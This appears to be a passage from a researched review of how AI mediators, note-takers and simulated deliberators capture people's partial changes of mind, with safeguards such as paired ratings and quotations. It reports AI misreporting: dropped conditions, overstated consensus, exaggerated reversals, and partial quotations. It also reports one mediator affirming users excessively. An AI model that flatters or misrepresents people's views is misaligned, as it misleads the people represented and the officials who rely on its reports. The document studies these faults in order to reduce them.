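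Specific details were more likely to be lost than general facts. GPT-5 rated the remaining facts as giving a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. With only the facts that every model still mentioned, the figure was about 90% or higher. Ruth's exemption could be lost in the same way, though the study tracked facts and not the conditions people set.

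The Habermas Machine has some protection against this, because it keeps everyone's original opinion when it revises a statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes a method for larger groups that would weaken this protection. A thousand residents would split into 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for everyone. If each stage kept 90% of conditions, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 73% (0.9³) would reach the final statement. The loss would build up at any rate below 100%. Residents could at least check the statements from each stage to see where their condition was dropped.

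### AI mediators in disputes

No published trial seems to have checked an AI mediator's record of concessions in a live workplace dispute or peace negotiation, and the closest evidence comes from role-play.

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 164 people played the jersey seller, with an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or none. Talks failed in 47.3% of cases with the AI mediator, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with none, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The sellers' messages also expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator spoke.

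The mediators could see how each side had rated the importance of each issue, but the sellers' ratings came from before the dispute. When sellers rated the issues again afterwards, their new ratings correlated with the old ones at only 0.58. Some may have answered carelessly, but others had probably changed their priorities, which would mean the mediator was using outdated ratings.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, avoided this problem by bringing in the AI after people had already negotiated a deal. In their experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed new terms, which replaced the original deal only if both sides accepted. Both sides accepted 87% of the time, and people in these pairs were 0.74 points more satisfied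 with the final deal on a seven-point scale.

The timing matters because a concession can be costly while the price is still open. A buyer who admits to needing the address urgently may have to pay more for it. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale. Yang and Nyarko also describe an older negotiation program that suggested deals based on preferences people had stated beforehand. Its users said their preferences had shifted during the talks, which made the suggestions unattractive.

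### How a misread concession could do harm

An AI mediator could create a false consensus by reporting agreement that doesn't exist. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) found something similar in simulations. Shao took real groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with a model that started from that person's answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the model groups, or 95.6% with the models' reasoning mode on. When Shao reworded the puzzle, 74% of the model groups with reasoning mode on agreed on a wrong answer.

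That is a warning for any platform where AI representatives deliberate in people's place, but it doesn't show that an AI mediating between real people would invent agreement. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people rated their own views, so the machine didn't invent the convergence. The harm there would come later, if someone presented a widely endorsed statement as proof that everybody now supported the same plan. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tracked how outsiders used the statements.

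A mediator could also treat a concession as a commitment. Suppose Ruth says privately that she could accept cars on weekday mornings if the council monitored the air, and the mediator proposes weekday mornings without the monitoring. In both dispute experiments, nothing was final until each side accepted it, so she could refuse. But the shopkeeper would have a good idea of how far she might go, and could ask for more. No study here has recorded this, so it too is inferred.

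People who expect a mediator to misreport them might concede less. Researchers have observed people holding back information when sharing it could hurt them. Yang and Nyarko point out that both sides gain from openness, but only the person who opens up risks exploitation. They cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which location a buyer valued most. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, when doing so could push down the price, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterwards. We can only infer that fear of being misquoted would have a similar effect. Using an AI mediator could make people more open, since some studies have found that people tell a machine more than they tell a person, though others have found no difference.

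### Human mediators simplify too

A defender of AI mediation can fairly reply that human mediators also forget conditions and smooth over doubts. Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised people's opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment were often vague. One told the two sides only that they would "have to make some compromises". The AI tended to suggest complete packages, which give people something definite to accept or correct but contain more details that could be wrong.

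The human mediators in both of those studies were amateurs, but Bergen and Kraus (2026) used professionals in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. In their study, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours by talking with either an AI or a professional mediator for eight to ten minutes. The AI's average error in inferring the students' preferences was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals. This is the best evidence here that a model can understand what somebody wants at least as well as a trained person. But the students described their preferences at only one point in time, and the test didn't include a change of mind.

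The professionals may have been better at leaving students room to make concessions. After talking to them, students rated the disputed issues an average of 0.36 points less important than before on a five-point scale. After talking to the AI, they rated them 0.20 points more important. The AI had also affirmed what students said about twice as often as the professionals had, in 36.6% of its messages compared with 18.9% of theirs. Bergen and Kraus suspected that this had made the students more rigid, and new instructions cut the AI's rate to 16.8% in a second study. With so few students, the difference in ratings could be due to chance. If it is real, the AI understood the students' positions more accurately than the professionals did but left the students less willing to make concessions.

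## What would keep a partial change of mind intact?

A council choosing between two AI note-takers needs to know how often each one exaggerates a change of mind and how often it misses one. Overall accuracy doesn't measure either. Suppose 100 people discuss the high street. By the end, 60 have kept their view, 30 have partly revised it and 10 have reversed it. A tool reports 12 of the 30 partial revisions as reversals and gets everybody else right.

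| What happened | Reported as no change | Reported as partial revision | Reported as reversal | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Partial revision | 0 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Reversal | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total reported | 60 | 18 | 22 | 100 |

The tool is 88% accurate, but it reports 22 reversals when there were only 10, so more than half of the reversals it reports are false. Its rate of overstated change is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Another tool could also score 88% while reporting the same 12 people as unchanged, understating their change.

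Correct totals can also mislead. If a tool swapped the 10 reversals with 10 of the partial revisions, it would still report 60, 30 and 10, but everyone it listed as a reversal would be a partial revision. The council therefore needs the whole table for each tool. It also needs to check the 18 people in the middle, because a report that Ruth now insists on morning deliveries would count as a partial revision even though it gets her condition wrong.

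### What such a test needs

One hundred people are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. With 12 errors among 30 partial revisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 25% to 58%. If the proportions stayed the same, around 1,000 participants would give 120 errors among 300 partial revisions, narrowing the interval to about 35% to 46%.

For each person, the researchers would need the conversation that the tool reads, answers to separate questions about stance, confidence, conditions and reasons from before and after it, and the person's own account of what changed. Ratings can't reveal a new exemption, and an account alone may be unreliable, since people in the Habermas Machine experiments often said their view hadn't changed while preferring the group's statement to their own. Two readers who haven't seen the tool's reports could then decide which row of the table each person belongs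 in.

Existing data cover parts of this. DEBATE has transcripts and private ratings from before and after each discussion, but participants had to justify only their first rating. Posters on r/changemyview explain what changed but give no ratings. A DEBATE-style discussion would supply most of what is missing if it ended with one more question, such as "What, if anything, is different about your view now?"

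The timing of the questions also matters. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,173 Americans their opinion of a policy three times: after a short briefing, after seven minutes of preparation and after a discussion in groups of three. Some people prepared by talking to a chatbot that asked them about their reasoning. Their opinions changed after the preparation, whereas those of people who wrote alone or watched an unrelated video changed after the discussion. A study that first asked for opinions just before the discussion would have missed the change in the chatbot group.

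The researchers sensibly measured people's certainty only at the second and third points, because asking earlier might itself have prompted reflection. They had assigned people to the three activities at random, so comparing the groups at the second point can still show how the preparation affected certainty on average. But without a measurement at the first point, nobody can tell how much any one person's certainty changed during the preparation.

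### A stance that moves argument by argument

Most simulations let the language model decide how far an argument should move someone. Fine-tuning on human discussions can make the results more realistic, but it doesn't explain any particular change. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, use a formula instead. Their system controls a simulated participant in five steps:

1. A language model splits each incoming message into separate claims and marks each one as for or against the proposition.
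2. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of arguments, scores each claim's strength from 0 to 1.
3. If two claims on the same side are nearly identical, the system counts only the stronger one.
4. The formula combines the claims with the starting view to give a stance, S, between −1 (against) and 1 (for).
5. A language model writes a reply that expresses this stance.

When the starting view comes from a real person, the formula is:

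L = a · ℓ + Σ pᵢ ln(1 + u · sᵢ)

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Here ℓ is the starting view in *log-odds*, a scale with no upper or lower limit, where separate pieces of evidence add up. Each claim has a direction, pᵢ, which is 1 if the claim is in favor and −1 if it is against, and a strength, sᵢ. The two settings are *evidence uptake*, u, which sets how much the claims count, and *anchoring*, a, which sets how much the starting view counts. The six points on DEBATE's scale become log-odds of −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

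Suppose Ruth starts at 5 out of 6 in favour of the closure, so ℓ is 1.5 and S is 0.64. Set a to 1 and u to 0.4. The neighbour's argument about disabled drivers has a strength of 0.8, and the shopkeeper's argument about trade has a strength of 0.6. Both count against the closure:

L = 1.5 − ln(1.32) − ln(1.24) = 1.5 − 0.278 − 0.215 = 1.007

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−1.007)) − 1 = 0.46

Ruth still supports the closure, but less firmly. Anyone who doubts the result can see how much each argument contributed. If the shopkeeper repeats the same point in similar words, Ruth's stance should not change.

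However, the settings have a large effect. In one test, simulated participants using GPT-4o-mini started at about 0.93 in favour of compulsory voting and heard 15 rounds of opposing arguments. When u was 0.2, they ended at 0.81, which is a partial revision. When u was 1, they ended at −0.49, which is a reversal. A researcher who chose the wrong setting could therefore create either error.

### Replaying real discussions

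Yang and colleagues tested the formula against data from 2,495 human participants in DEBATE. They gave it each person's first rating and the arguments that person had received, then compared the final stance it calculated with the person's own. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses heavily, for stances on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Group | People | Average movement | Error if we assume no change | Error with the formula |
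|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,495 | 0.283 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved the way the arguments pointed | 542 | 0.619 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved the opposite way | 400 | 0.633 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

The remaining 174 people moved after hearing weak or evenly balanced arguments.

Across all the people combined, the formula did only about 5% better than assuming no change. Some of that gain may have little to do with the arguments. When a is below 1, the formula pulls every starting view toward the middle before it counts any arguments, which alone can reduce large errors. A simpler rule that added up the same arguments without this pull had an error of 0.488, almost the same as assuming no change.

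The formula did much better for the 542 people whose ratings moved in the direction the arguments supported. But Yang and colleagues used people's final ratings to group them, then fitted separate settings to each group. The 0.395 figure therefore measures how well the formula can reconstruct a change that has already happened. As the researchers say, it doesn't show that anyone could choose the right settings for a person in advance. The same applies to the near-perfect result for people whose ratings didn't move.

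Of the 942 people who changed their rating after hearing a clear balance of arguments, 400 moved against that balance. A tool that guessed the direction of change from those arguments would therefore be wrong 42% of the time. The 400 may have distrusted the speaker or found the arguments unconvincing, or the system may have missed what persuaded them. The replay also left out everything that people said themselves, which makes it closer to forecasting than to note-taking. Ruth's own remarks should be better evidence of her view than the shopkeeper's, but nobody has tested the formula on remarks like hers.

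Even with perfect settings, the formula couldn't represent a condition such as "only if disabled drivers can get in", because each claim has to count for or against the closure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't represent partial agreement or a trade-off between values. They suggest a separate score for each part of an issue, but they leave open how to combine the scores into an overall stance.

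### Merging opinions before writing about them

Summarising many people's opinions raises a different problem, because the model has to weigh conflicting opinions while it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* separates the weighing from the writing. One model turns each text into structured opinions, a formula merges them, and a second model only puts the result into words.

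The researchers tested this on film reviews. For each critic, c, the system records a score between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive) on seven aspects, including plot, performances and pacing. It then considers every way of marking the seven aspects 0 or 1, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The distance between a combination, w, and a critic is:

d(w, c) = Σⱼ |wⱼ − cⱼ|

The sum skips any aspect the critic didn't mention. The system adds up the distances to all the critics and picks the combination with the smallest total. If several combinations tie, it averages them.

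The formula is very similar to majority voting, although the paper presents it as an alternative. Each aspect adds its own part to the total, so the best mark for an aspect is 1 if the critics' average score on it is above 0.5, and 0 if the average is below 0.5. When the critics' scores are all 0 or 1, this is a majority vote on each aspect. A film whose plot 51% of critics liked therefore gets the same mark for plot as one whose plot every critic liked.

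A cut-off like this can turn one person's partial revision into a reversal for the whole group. Imagine merging three residents' views on whether the closure would be good for trade:

| | Ruth | Neighbour | Shopkeeper | Distance if the mark is 1 | Distance if the mark is 0 | Merged mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1 (good for trade) |
| After the meeting | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 (bad for trade) |

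Only Ruth's view has changed, and she still thinks the closure would probably help. Two of the three residents lean that way, yet the merged record has changed from good to bad. The second model would then write that residents expect the closure to harm trade, and nothing in its input would show that most of them don't.

In the published results, merging improved weaker models' summaries a lot and stronger models' very little, compared with giving the model all the reviews and asking it to combine them itself. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 0 to 10 on several qualities, including how clearly they expressed disagreement between critics.

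| Model | Score for disagreement, reviews given directly | Score for disagreement, opinions merged first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |

The gains for the Llama models come partly from avoiding complete failures. In the paper's example, both models responded to the reviews with computer code or instructions for writing it instead of a summary. Merging gave them a much easier task.

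The method also doesn't easily explain the scores for disagreement. Except in ties, a merged record doesn't show whether critics disagreed about an aspect, only that they liked some aspects and disliked others. In the same example, the merged summaries are positive about the performances and negative about the plot, but none includes the fact that critics differed on either. GPT-4.1 may have given credit for contrasts between aspects, although the question was about disagreement between critics.

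A structured record could still help, because an official can inspect it before a model turns it into prose. For a consultation, the record would have to keep the spread of views and any conditions next to each merged mark. "Two expect it to help, one of them with doubts, and one expects harm" would describe the three residents accurately. The paper didn't test a record like this.

### Two ratings

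The simplest safeguard is to have people rate their own view before and after a discussion. If Ruth's rating drops from 6 to 4, a spreadsheet can calculate the change, so no model has to judge its size. This guards against overstated and missed change, provided the scale is fine enough and nobody later reduces the ratings to "for" and "against". A separate question about confidence would distinguish a moderate view she holds firmly from a strong one she doubts.

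Asking people to rate their view before and after a discussion usually takes a few seconds per question, but someone has to plan it before the discussion starts. Asking can also affect the answers. Many of the experiments described earlier used paired ratings to measure change, and simulated participants were less biased when the model was given the person's first rating. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving a note-taking model both ratings makes its written account of the change more accurate.

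Ratings still leave out conditions and reasons. If Ruth answers 5 both times because the exemption has settled her one worry, neither her ratings nor a graded stance label would show a change.

### The person's own words

Keeping a quotation next to each label can preserve what the label leaves out. If the label is "supports the closure" and the quotation is "I'd still close it, so long as disabled drivers can get in", a reader can see that the label omits a condition. The quotation also lets a reader notice when a person has been wrongly labelled as reversing their position.

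This works only if the quotation is real, which software can check by searching the transcript. Models differ widely in how accurately they quote. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that drafts education plans from interviews and attaches the parent's words to each concern. On ten interviews, 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations matched the transcript exactly, compared with 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 40.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ignoring punctuation differences raised both of the lower figures to 59.4%. The prompt hadn't told the models to copy word for word, so a clearer instruction might have helped. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) traced a sample of 21 quotations from a model's analysis of interviews and found all of them in the data.

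A genuine quotation may not support the label. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about medical guidelines and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. In most of Claude Opus 5's failures, the quotation supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same source material for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the model had often quoted too little.

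The same fault would matter a lot for Ruth, even though guidelines aren't opinions. A model could label her "supports the closure" and quote "I'd still close it" as evidence, leaving out the condition that follows. Because the quotation would be exact, a busy official might trust the label more. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that readers often take the presence of a citation as proof. It would be safer to keep the whole remark and any later remark on the same subject, though no study here has tried this.

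People also have to read the quotations. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study of interviews about health services, a model and human researchers sometimes picked the same quotations, but the model often interpreted them too generally. The researchers used its summaries mainly to find relevant passages, and often went back to the transcripts for context. That takes time, but less than doing the whole analysis by hand, which took one researcher 20 hours for three transcripts on four topics. Quotations can also identify people, so a council might have to keep them out of its public report.

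### Asking the person

Ruth knows more about her own view than any checker does, so the most direct safeguard is to show her the report and ask whether it is right. She could correct a reversal she never made, a missing condition or a wrong reason. But this works only if she reads the report closely and is willing to object.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested a version of this in a survey of 1,800 Americans. For one group, a chatbot sorted people's written answers into categories and then asked them to confirm its choice. It was moderately accurate, but its error rate was slightly inflated because some people agreed with whatever it suggested, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. The chatbots' questions also drew out more detailed answers but made people's experience of the survey slightly worse.

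The chatbot was built on GPT-3, which is now very old, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes for people to accept. The topics were also simpler than a change of mind, and included people's jobs, where they got their news and which national issue mattered most. Acquiescence could be a bigger problem with a partial revision, because an incomplete report is easy to accept. If a chatbot asked Ruth, "You support the closure, is that right?", she could honestly say yes, and the record would then include her approval but not her condition.

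A better question might be "What would have to be true for you to support this?" or "What have I left out?" The chatbot could also offer several positions, such as "close the street", "close it only with an exemption" and "don't close it", and ask which is nearest to the person's view. Barari and colleagues suggest offering a list when the chatbot is unsure of the category, but they don't report comparing lists with yes/no questions.

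Timing probably matters too. Few Habermolt users ever revised an opinion that their AI representative had submitted. The platform sends each user a weekly email about the action that a model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Low and colleagues suggest asking people to review while they are already using the platform. At a residents' meeting, the equivalent would be a one-minute check before everyone goes home. More thorough methods take longer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a process that records people's values in a form that others can trace back to what each person said, and it took participants a median of 15 minutes.

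When someone does make a correction, the form should include a question about the reason. Low and colleagues propose two options, "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". If Ruth chose the first, the council would know that the tool had made a mistake and could correct earlier reports too. If she chose the second, the earlier reports might have been accurate when the tool wrote them, and the council should keep them as a record of how her view developed.

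The corrections could also supply data for the table at the start of this section. If the tool wrote that Ruth now opposes the closure, and she changed this to "supports it with an exemption" because the tool had got it wrong, that would count as one partial revision reported as a reversal. The council couldn't count every uncorrected report as accurate, because some people won't have read theirs and others will have agreed too readily. It would need to interview a random sample of the people who made no corrections to estimate how many errors remained.
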